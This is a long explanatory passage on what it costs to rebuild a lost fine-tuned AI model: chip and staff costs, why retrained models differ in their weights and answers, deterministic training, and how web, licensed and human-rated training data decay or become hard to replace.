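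The chips also work less efficiently, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on training a language model from scratch, gives 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations over 4,000 chip-hours for the stages after the base model was finished. That is 25 trillion operations per second per chip, about 8% of the rated speed of the A100 chips used. An H100 running at 8% of its rated speed would do about 80 trillion per second, so a job would take five times as long as the 400 trillion figure implies.

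Reinforcement learning on a small model is still affordable. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports an average training time of 38 hours on eight H100s for a model with 8 billion weights. That is 307 chip-hours, which cost $840. Model size is a poor guide to the cost of these runs, since in the same experiments a model with 0.6 billion weights took over 12 hours while one with 1.5 billion took about 9.

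Large reasoning models are expensive to train. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn its existing base model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. The company estimated the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues released a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, then continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, or nearly 113,000 chip-hours.

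The table prices these and other jobs at $2.74, although some of them ran on different chips.

| Work | Chip-hours | At $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a 30-billion-weight model, one run | up to 24 | $66 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 billion weights, one run | 307 | $840 |
| EngGPT2, all stages after the base model | 4,000 | $11,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, first fine-tuning stage, four runs | 36,864 | $101,000 |
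| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra reinforcement learning | 112,896 | $309,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all stages after the base model | 147,000 | $403,000 |

Many fine-tunes at ordinary companies are probably closer to the top of this table than the bottom. A company that wants a model to follow its letter format or sort customer complaints doesn't need three weeks of reinforcement learning.

### First-time cost and repeat cost

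A team training a model for the first time doesn't know which settings will work, so it tries several and throws most of the results away. If the model is later lost but the team still has the recipe (the exact base model, data, code and settings, and which checkpoint it chose), it can repeat only the run that worked.

Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the weights, in the first fine-tuning stage of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Each run used 256 chips for 36 hours. Repeating one run would take 9,216 chip-hours and cost about $25,000, compared with 36,864 chip-hours and about $101,000 for all four. The researchers also merged checkpoints at the end of that stage, so a faithful repeat may need more than one run.

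DeepSeek's figures show a similar gap between developing a model and retraining it. Of the 147,000 chip-hours, DeepSeek used 101,000 on R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, 5,000 on creating training answers, and 41,000 on R1 itself. If it lost only R1, repeating that last step would take 28% of the total. The original work took more than 147,000 chip-hours, because that figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of its method on a smaller model.

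Research papers suggest how much computing goes into work that nobody would repeat to retrain a lost model. *DeepLoop* (2026) reports 3,700 chip-hours for the main published experiments and about 7,000 more for variants and tests that the researchers left out of the paper. For *LinMix*, the published experiments took about 34,000 chip-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought the total to 51,000. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single run took 2 to 6 hours on one chip, but the original campaign took about 2,500 H100-hours. It covered nine combinations of model and task, so each combination used, on average, as much computing as 46 to 139 runs.

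Those ratios are too high for most companies, because researchers run many experiments just to compare methods, while a company needs only one model that works. Still, if a company tries thirty versions before it is satisfied, its first-time chip bill is thirty times the price of the final run.

Staff time usually costs more than computing. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 1 billion tokens. The first time, three engineers work on it for 13 weeks and do 30 runs. Doctors check three candidate models, reading 500 sample letters from each at five minutes a letter. Later the hospital loses the model but still has the recipe and the data. Two engineers then spend two weeks on three runs, to allow for a crash or a disappointing result, and the doctors check one model. Everyone's time costs $150 an hour, including overheads. These figures are all assumptions, except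 the chip-hours and their price.

| | First time | Repeat with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8,750 hours, $24,000 | 875 hours, $2,400 |
| Engineers | 1,560 hours, $234,000 | 160 hours, $24,000 |
| Doctors' evaluation | 125 hours, $18,750 | 42 hours, $6,250 |
| Total | about $277,000 | about $33,000 |

Repeating the work costs about an eighth as much as doing it the first time, and chips make up less than a tenth of the bill in both columns. The hospital still needs doctors to check the new model, because its weights won't be the same as the old one's. Wages were also the larger part of the audited loss in the Beijing case.

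AI agents may reduce the engineers' share of the cost. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes agents running experiments on a biological model for a month, at a total cost of $7,703. Chips cost $4,040, at $2 per hour, and the two main language models behind the agents cost $3,339. The remaining $324 can hardly include pay for the people who steered the work. Still, if agents can do most of the search for good settings, losing a recipe will matter less than the table shows.

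### Testing Sysdig's estimate

Clark puts the direct cost of recovering a "representative" fine-tuned company model at around $75,000 to $500,000. This covers cloud chips for several training runs and engineers' time to manage them. He doesn't give the size of the model, the number of runs, the chip-hours or the rate of pay, so readers can't recalculate the figure. He is also inconsistent about the upper end, since he opens the report by saying that training a single model can cost "upwards of $500,000".

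The range is plausible as a first-time cost. The hospital's $277,000 falls in the middle of it, and Clark's reasoning matches the formula. He calls the hardware cost of a single run "relatively modest" and says that the experiments and labour add up. Spending on chips alone would rarely reach the range. At $800 per run, the hospital would have to train its model 94 times to spend $75,000.

Clark's range is too high an estimate of recovery costs for a team that kept its recipe and data. Retraining the hospital's model costs less than half of his minimum. His figure fits a team that lost everything, which could easily happen if the code and settings were on the same storage as the weights. Even that team would probably spend less than it did the first time, because its engineers would remember a good deal, such as which base model they used and which ideas failed.

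Some owners would pay more than $500,000 to retrain a lost fine-tuned model. Clark's estimate doesn't appear to cover rebuilding training data lost with the model. A company that had done as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek would spend about $400,000 on chips, not including staff pay.

Clark also stresses that the figures are per model, and that companies often keep several variants on the same storage. Multiplying the figures by the number of variants would usually overstate the loss. A company that trained ten adapters with the same code on ten customers' data needs ten runs and ten evaluations, but it has to work out the recipe only once.

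Sysdig sells security software, so it benefits from a high estimate. The estimate may still be right, but a company deciding what to spend on backups should use its own figures for runs, hours and wages in the formula, which takes an afternoon.

### How long rebuilding takes

A single training run is often much shorter than the "weeks or months" Clark describes. The 70-billion-weight model needs at least thirteen 80 GB chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. These would finish the 292 chip-hours in about 18 hours. Months are realistic for long training on few chips. The 29,167 chip-hours would take 76 days on the same two servers, or nine and a half days on 128 chips.

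A company that owns no chips has to find some before it can retrain a lost model. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring of 2026, analysts who help AI companies rent chips compare finding a cluster to trying to buy drugs. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quotes brokers who think some start-ups had rented too much. A victim who needed 128 connected chips in April might have waited weeks for them, while one who needed them in December could probably have had them quickly. Because companies can't choose when they are attacked, a recovery plan should allow for a shortage.

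Runs also take longer than planned. Ettinger and colleagues could do a full set of runs for one stage of their reasoning model in about 18 hours, but the work took several days because their cluster was unstable. They also lost at least one of the five days of their final reinforcement learning runs to instability. Evaluating and merging the checkpoints from the first fine-tuning stage took another 12 hours.

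The formula leaves out what the owner loses while waiting. If ten people can't do their normal work for three weeks, their time costs $180,000 at $150 per hour, more than five times the hospital's whole repeat bill, though in practice most of them would find other useful work. Lost service is harder to estimate because it depends on what the model did. The hospital's doctors can write their own discharge letters for two weeks, at some cost in overtime. A company that sells access to its model may have to refund its customers, and some of them won't come back.

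A temporary replacement reduces this loss. The owner might use an older version of the model, the base model with detailed instructions, or a commercial model paid for by the token. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell sharply during 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If the replacement works well enough, the owner may decide not to rebuild.

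### Whether falling prices make rebuilding cheaper

The cost of retraining may not fall every year, because the rental price of chips hasn't fallen steadily. According to SemiAnalysis figures that IntuitionLabs cites, the H100 rate fell from $6.62 per hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. The long run of 29,167 chip-hours would have cost $193,000 at the first price and $83,000 at the second. Prices then became erratic. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the rate on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented old ones. Phillips found that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions over the year.

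Newer chips don't necessarily lower the cost either. On the same day in September, Nvidia's B200 cost $6.75 per hour on Ornn, slightly more than twice the H100's price, so the B200 saves money only if it does more than twice as much work per hour on the job.

None of this changes the total cost of an ordinary fine-tune much. If chip prices halved, the hospital's first-time cost would fall by $12,000, or 4%. Cheaper chips mainly help owners with long runs or a lot of reinforcement learning, where chips are most of the bill. Cheaper tokens help a wider group, since many teams pay a stronger model to write training examples or score the new model's answers.

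Better public models can also make it pointless to repeat the original training exactly. Somebody who loses a two-year-old fine-tune may get a better result by training a current base model on the same data. But the old training settings may not suit the new model, in which case they would have to redo part of the original search for good settings.

### Why frontier models are a different case

Everything so far assumes that the base model survives or that the owner can download it again. A company that trained its own base model privately can't download a replacement, and the base model usually accounts for most of the cost. EngGPT2's developers estimate that its entire training took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost €500,000, with only 4,000 of those hours spent on the stages after the base model. R1's $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for its base model, according to Scientific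 American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Having the recipe helps much less here, because even one run takes an enormous amount of computing. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model in 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. They had already developed the recipe on smaller models and made few changes along the way, so repeating the run would cost fairly close to that. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, it would cost $3.8 million.

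The largest models cost far more. The software developer Willison gives a figure of 30.84 million chip-hours for Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, or about $85 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. The best models of late 2026 have probably cost more than that.

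Time and the supply of chips may be bigger obstacles than money. On 16,000 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours take 80 days, and few companies have that many connected chips idle. A frontier laboratory would have to divert them from training its next model, and by the time it had rebuilt the old one, competitors might have released something better. Unless customers depended on that exact model, the laboratory would probably do better to finish the next one sooner.

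## Why does repeating the training not return the same model?

A second training run with the same data, code and settings usually gives a model that is about as good as the lost one on average, but its weights and some of its answers are different. The differences are small if the owner still has the base model and repeats only the fine-tune, but much larger if the owner has to train the base model again.

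### Where the variation comes from

Training programs use random numbers to shuffle the examples and to set the starting values of any new weights, such as one of the two matrices in a LoRA adapter. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists these as the two main ways chance affects a fine-tune. The numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. A team that recorded its seed can repeat both the shuffle and the starting weights if the software still uses the numbers in the same way.

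The seed doesn't control rounding. A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100,000,000 + 0.000001 − 100,000,000, which comes to zero in single precision, a common number format. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct 0.000001.

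An AI chip splits a long sum among many small processors that work at the same time. In the fastest code, each processor adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which they finish varies from run to run. So the same chip can get slightly different results from the same inputs.

Changing the chip or the software library can also change the order in which numbers are added. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that high-performance libraries choose how to split a sum based on the chip type and matrix size. Successive generations of Nvidia chips also round differently inside their matrix units, in ways Nvidia doesn't document. A victim who rents whatever chips are available after an attack will probably run into both effects.

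Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model generates its own training examples, picking each token at random with a preference for likely ones. One different token can lead to a different answer, a different score and a different correction to the weights. The altered model then generates the next batch of answers. According to *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, reinforcement learning also amplifies tiny numerical mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them.

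### How a rounding error grows

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, followed these errors through a whole training run. A published model with a billion weights had been trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They repeated that training twice on their own chips, using the same seed, data order and starting weights.

In a short test of such identical runs, nearly all the tables of weights differed after the first step, by about 0.00025%. By step 100, the difference had grown to about 2%. At the end of the full run, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a model trained from a different random seed. Yet the reruns predicted unseen text about as well as the original.

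Distance between weights can exaggerate a difference in behaviour, because two networks can do the same calculation with their parts in a different order. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also compared models' answers. They very slightly changed the weights of a model with 77 million weights partway through training, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on exactly the same data. After a change at step 2,000, both copies got 56% of 200 multiple-choice questions right but gave different answers to 28 of the questions. After a change of the same size at step 4,000, they gave the same answer to every question.

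Changing the optimizer state had about as much effect as changing the weights. A run that resumes with the right weights but slightly different optimizer averages can therefore produce a different model.

The same experiment had a smaller effect on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After 1,000 further steps, the two copies disagreed on about 0.5% to 1.3% of the questions in three tests, although about a third of the texts they wrote were no longer identical. Size may explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues also continued training an existing model here instead of training one from scratch. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives some support to the size explanation, because it reports that models trained from different seeds drift apart and then, if they are large enough, slowly become more alike again.

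Researchers had seen this sensitivity in smaller networks. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit of one starting weight in an image classifier. According to Chang and colleagues, the final performance then varied about as much as it did with any other source of randomness. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that changing one weight early in training is enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge.

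### Same average, different answers

In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues called the wider problem underspecification, meaning that many different models can fit the same training data and score equally well on the test. Companies that regularly replace their models call the changed predictions churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn can disrupt systems built around the old model even when accuracy hasn't improved.

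Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured it directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on 13 tasks, five times each with different seeds. On BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and hardly varied, but two of the five models typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. For every 1,000 questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

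| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 824 | 26 |
| First model wrong | 26 | 124 |

The two groups of 26 cancel out, so both models score 85%. On a test of word meanings, where accuracy was only 68%, two models disagreed on 21% of the questions. Models agreed somewhat more on tasks with more training data, but the trend was weak.

With larger models, even average accuracy can change between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same adapter fine-tune on a model with 35 billion weights, where only the seed differed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe in the same project. All three models still reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. A quick look at a rebuilt model's output might therefore miss a loss of accuracy.

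Repeated reinforcement learning runs produced similar average scores. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs from the same fine-tuned model of 35 billion weights had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a spread of about 2 points among three nearly identical runs of a smaller model. *SD-Search* (2026) reports a standard deviation over five seeds of 0.8 points for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. These averages may hide disagreements between runs on individual items, like those on BoolQ.

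Some runs turn out worse than others. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs on models with up to 410 million weights, found that training mostly went the same way regardless of the random seed, with a few outliers.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different random seeds agree less reliably on rare words than on common ones. If that also holds for fine-tuned models, the hospital's rebuilt model would be most likely to differ from the old one on drug names and unusual diagnoses, so these may need extra attention.

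### Repeating only the fine-tune

An owner who still has the exact base model is in a much better position. Chang and colleagues gave all their models the same fine-tuning, which included safety data, and then tested them on 3,212 prompts designed to get around the safety training. They measured how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts succeeded, using a correlation corrected for chance in the sampling of answers. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

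| What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How the fine-tuning was spread over the chips | 1.00 |
| Order of the fine-tuning examples | 0.985 |
| Base model trained again from the same seed | 0.844 |
| Base model trained from another seed | 0.814 |
| Base model trained on other data | 0.779 |

Repeating the fine-tune on the original base model brought back almost exactly the same weaknesses. Retraining the base model did not, and reusing the original seed helped very little. In terms of weaknesses, a base model retrained on the same data was only slightly closer to the original than one trained on different data.

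Small fine-tunes may be less repeatable than these. Chang and colleagues trained on more than 800,000 examples before a further stage on answer pairs, and many company datasets are far smaller. The Greek adapters also started from one base model and still ended 7.7 points apart. Recording the seed is easy, and reusing it removes at least the variation from the shuffle and the starting weights.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

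A team can repeat a training run exactly, but it needs the same data in the same order, the same seeds and library versions, and usually the same type and number of chips with the work divided among them in the same way. The code must also add numbers in a fixed order. vLLM's *Reproducibility* shows what this involves for reinforcement learning. The user has to remove one fast library, switch on deterministic modes in both the training software and the software that generates answers, and fix the method chips use to combine their results.

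Fixing the order slows training because processors have to wait for one another. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used library, cuts throughput by up to 37.9%. That figure covers only the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, so a whole run slows down less. According to the documentation for verl, a program for reinforcement learning, deterministic mode typically slows training by 10% to 30% overall, or more if a separate model scores the answers. The documentation recommends the mode only for debugging, regression testing and research.

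Making training repeatable now slows it down less. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds the partial results to whole numbers on a common scale before adding them. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, so no processor has to wait, and the backward pass runs 1.05 times as fast as the fastest ordinary version. Generating answers repeatably, which reinforcement learning also requires, has become faster too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 61.5% for a method published in September 2025 and about 34% for a later version.

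Several groups have made training exactly repeatable. DeepSeek built deterministic code for every stage of training its latest models, with minimal loss of speed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs on a model with 8 billion weights produced identical training curves. Training is harder to repeat exactly for agents that use outside tools. The tools take a different amount of time in each run, so requests reach the model in an unpredictable order, according to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*.

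Most of these methods repeat a run only on the same kind of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a published training run whose individual steps anyone can recompute, bit for bit, on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that an earlier way of getting identical results on different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal training. The *CertiSum* method has low overhead and was used to train a model with 8 billion weights identically on AMD and Nvidia chips.

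Repeatable training is still a poor substitute for a backup, because the owner has to keep every input and pay for the whole run again. If it reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, it would also add about $9,000 to $34,000 to an $80,000 run, far more than it costs to keep a copy of a 140 GB weights file. Repeatable training makes more sense for teams that already want it for finding faults.

### When part of the recipe is gone

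Sometimes the owner can't repeat the training at all because a third party has withdrawn something it depends on. For example, if the publisher of a public base model takes it down and nobody kept a copy, the owner has to fine-tune a different base model.

A retired teacher model causes a similar problem. The Olmo Instruct model was trained partly on answers generated by GPT-4.1, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. Saved copies of those answers can still be used for training, but anyone who has lost them would have to generate replacements with a newer model. The replacements would differ from the originals, so the training would use a new dataset.

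Customers who fine-tune a provider's model on the provider's own servers have the least control. OpenAI's customers have no file to back up because the company doesn't give them the weights of their fine-tuned GPT models. Under its current terms, a fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, so fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will also stop working on 14 January. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

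Those customers can't simply move their fine-tune to a newer OpenAI model either. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organizations that hadn't used it before, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers. If a hosted fine-tune is lost after that date, the customer can't retrain it there, even with all the data and settings, and would depend on OpenAI to restore it. OpenAI made a similar but smaller change in October 2024 when, according to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped new fine-tuning of two older models but left existing fine-tunes running.

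Customers of a hosted service can keep their training data, settings, and a good sample of the model's answers. They can use the data to fine-tune a model whose weights they can download, then use the answers to check how closely it matches the original.

### Testing the rebuilt model

Since a retrained model is a new model, the old test results don't apply to it. The team should run the original tests again and compare individual answers with any saved from the old model. For a model that sorts complaints, software can list the cases where the category changed, and staff need only read those. The hospital has a harder job because two models will rarely write the same letter word for word. Its doctors have to check whether the diagnosis, the drugs and the doses are right.

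Safety tests need repeating even when the training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with more of the 440 unsafe test requests than the model they started from. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap came from randomness in how the models generated answers during the test, so each model is worth testing more than once.

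A test of reasonable size can also miss rare mistakes. If doctors find no dangerous error in 500 letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one letter in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. Doctors may have reviewed 50,000 of the lost model's letters, but its replacement starts without that record, so it is sensible to check its letters more closely in the first weeks of use.

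If a regulator or a customer approved the old model, the owner should ask whether the approval covers a retrained version before putting it into service. That may depend on whether the approval names a particular set of weights or a method of producing them. The estimated recovery time should include the time needed to settle this question, which could easily be longer than the training.

### When a different model will do

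For many uses, none of this matters much. A newer model may work just as well for a company that drafts emails or summarizes meetings, because the company only needs good output and its staff correct the mistakes anyway. The same is probably true of the hospital, as long as its doctors read every letter before it goes out.

An equivalent model is not enough when people need the same case to get the same answer over time. If a lender lost its credit model and trained another with equal accuracy, and the two disagreed as often as the BoolQ models did, 5 in every 100 applicants would get a different decision for reasons unrelated to their finances. A researcher who lost a model halfway through labelling a dataset with it would have a similar problem, because the two halves would no longer be comparable.

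The exact weights also matter when somebody has to explain a past decision. If a patient is harmed and investigators want to know how the model handled the case, they can't reliably find out by running the same notes through a retrained model. They need the original weights, even if the hospital has long since switched to a better model.

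## Why can training data be harder to replace than weights?

An owner who loses a model's weights but still has the data and the training recipe can train a similar model by paying for chips and wages. Lost data can be recovered only if somebody else has a copy or can produce it again. Some datasets can be downloaded again for free, but others record events that nobody can repeat.

### Web pages and images that have disappeared

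Web text cannot always be collected again, because pages go offline. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses, from 2013 to 2023, against the Wayback Machine, the Archive's store of saved pages. About 26% of the pages were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of those, which left one page in ten neither online nor archived there. The real loss may be higher, because the check counted any page that loaded as live, whatever was on it.

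Image datasets are more fragile because their publishers often release only a list of links and captions, and each user has to download the images. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (Lakic, Rossetto and Bernstein, 2023) examined 24 web-sourced datasets with over 270 million links and found that more than 20% of the content was gone. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports about 10% dead links in LAION-5B, a list of about 5 billion images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

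More recent losses are larger. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) could download 98.3 million of 128 million images listed in CommonPool, a loss of 23% (*How Do Data Owners Say No?*). Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) had tried 371.8 million links from the same project by 3 April 2026, and 24% failed (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*). Websites refused access to 6.5% of the links, and another 6.4% led to missing pages. The two studies used different samples, so we can't tell from them whether the decay has slowed.

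A successful download may also be the wrong image, since a website's owner can put a new picture at an old address. *Theia* (2026) describes software that collected 100,000 images from a dataset of disaster photographs and had to guard against error pages saved as image files. When a link failed permanently, the software replaced it with one of the 1.7 million remaining. Substitutes are enough for a team that needs disaster photographs in general, but not for one that needs the exact images its old model learned from.

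### Websites that turn crawlers away

Many sites that are still online no longer allow crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. A site states its rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which can bar all of them or only particular ones.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens came from sites that fully barred at least one of the main AI or archiving organizations from crawling them. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5% to 7% overall, and from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest sources. These figures overstate what any one organization would lose. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, but sites with only 4.1% barred Meta. Terms of service were stricter,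 restricting crawling for 45% of C4.

Later surveys count websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025, and 9.5% blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Popular sites block more often. In the top 10,000, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) found 6,368 sites with a readable robots.txt file, of which 16.8% blocked OpenAI and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl. AnswerIndex first published a figure of about 25% for OpenAI because it had wrongly counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers.

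Growth in rules against AI crawlers may be slowing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites research that found a surge followed by slower growth, and a small but rising number of sites that invite the crawlers. Some publishers are still tightening their rules. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots by default* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now bar every crawler they haven't specifically allowed. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but some publishers also block them by technical means.

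These rules mainly affect teams that crawled the web themselves. A team that started from Common Crawl can download the same crawl again if it knows which one it used. C4, for instance, comes from the April 2019 crawl. The old crawls matter because some sites have since closed pages to Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational pages collected by Common Crawl. They found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had barred Common Crawl from by August 2025.

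A fresh crawl gives a different mix of text, though not necessarily a worse one. In FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, the share of tokens from news outlets rated highly for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 data to 0.26% in 2025. But the share of educational text was 9.7% from 2022 onwards, up from 8.3% before. A team could probably train a general model on the new crawl, but couldn't use it to study the news of 2020.

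### Licensed text, customer records and measurements

A publisher that licensed its archive still has the original, so a customer that loses its copy can ask for another. Whether the customer gets one, and at what price, depends on the contract and whether it is still in force. The parties can easily settle these terms when they sign.

A developer may hold the only copy of the private documents in its training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour. Even so, it estimates that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

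That is a poor estimate of what a victim would pay to replace public text, because other copies exist. It is a better estimate for a company's own reports, but still much too low. By this method, a million words would cost about $2,140 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

Customer records and logs describe past events, though sometimes the other party has a copy. The hospital's old discharge letters went to the patients' family doctors, who may have kept them. A company that loses 18 months of customer conversations has no such source. At the same volume of business, it would need another 18 months to collect as many. The new conversations would be about its current products, and the company might have to ask its customers for consent again.

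Whether measurements can be repeated depends on what they measured. A laboratory can run an experiment again, at full price, if it still has the samples and instruments. Ten test cars driving eight hours a day could replace 10,000 hours of road recordings in 125 days, but they wouldn't meet the same near-accidents. Nobody can record last winter's flood again. Published measurements may survive elsewhere, although these copies also become unavailable over time. The education writer Downes summarizes a paper that tested 2,166 links to research data and found 5.4% dead, with an estimated loss of 2.6% a year.

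### What human judgements cost

People supply labels, corrections and preference ratings, in which someone says which of two answers is better. The price of this data depends mostly on who does the judging.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commissioning ratings from ordinary online workers would cost about $1.30 per pair. Specialists can be cheap if the task is short and local pay is low. For *KoBLEX* (2025), Korean legal experts received about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 questions and answers, which took roughly two and a half hours. For *MRMR* (2025), annotators who had studied the subject spent 10 minutes on each question and validators another 4, at a base rate of $7 an hour.

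Experienced professionals cost far more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of AI-written legal work from practising lawyers. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so the researchers valued their time at rates of $125 and $1,000 an hour, which came to $48,500, or nearly $16 per judgement.

| Kind of judgement | Each | 20,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written pair, ranked by another model | $0.01–0.02 | $200–390 |
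| Korean legal experts | $0.94 | $19,000 |
| Ordinary online workers | $1.30 | $26,000 |
| Annotators with subject knowledge, at $7 an hour | $1.63 | $33,000 |
| Practising lawyers | $15.80 | $316,000 |

Suppose the hospital loses 20,000 sample answers that its doctors had rated. Rating them again at five minutes each would take 1,667 hours and cost $250,000 at $150 an hour. A second opinion on one answer in ten would bring the total to $275,000, more than eight times the $33,000 the hospital would pay to retrain its model with the recipe and data intact. If twenty doctors could each spare three hours a week, the work would take about seven months.

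Demonstrations, in which a person carries out a task for the model to imitate, can cost less than a rating or far more. For *OpenCUA* (2025), students and other annotators recorded 22,000 tasks on ordinary computer programs and websites. The work cost about $20,000, less than a dollar per task, but took six months. *ProfBench* (2025) reports that specialists with doctorates, business degrees or equivalent experience spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which involved writing a question, drawing up scoring criteria and judging several models' answers. At the hospital's $150 an hour, one such task would cost $1,500 to $3,000.

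The new ratings wouldn't match the old ones either. Two researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study judged the same 50 pairs of answers and agreed on 80% of the general answers but only 60% of the summaries. The hospital's own doctors might agree with their earlier ratings more often, if they still work there. Preference ratings also need to cover answers from the model in training, according to a textbook chapter published by Manning. If that model is lost too, the doctors will be rating answers from a different one.

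Some human ratings may not be worth replacing. In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, $200 to $400 of AI-generated ratings was enough for good results. Human ratings did better on general helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but only at a budget of $13,000, and on summaries they never matched the AI-generated ratings. An AI judge scored these results, but it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The tests covered everyday requests and summaries of Reddit posts, so the results may not hold for ratings based on a hospital's rules for discharge letters.

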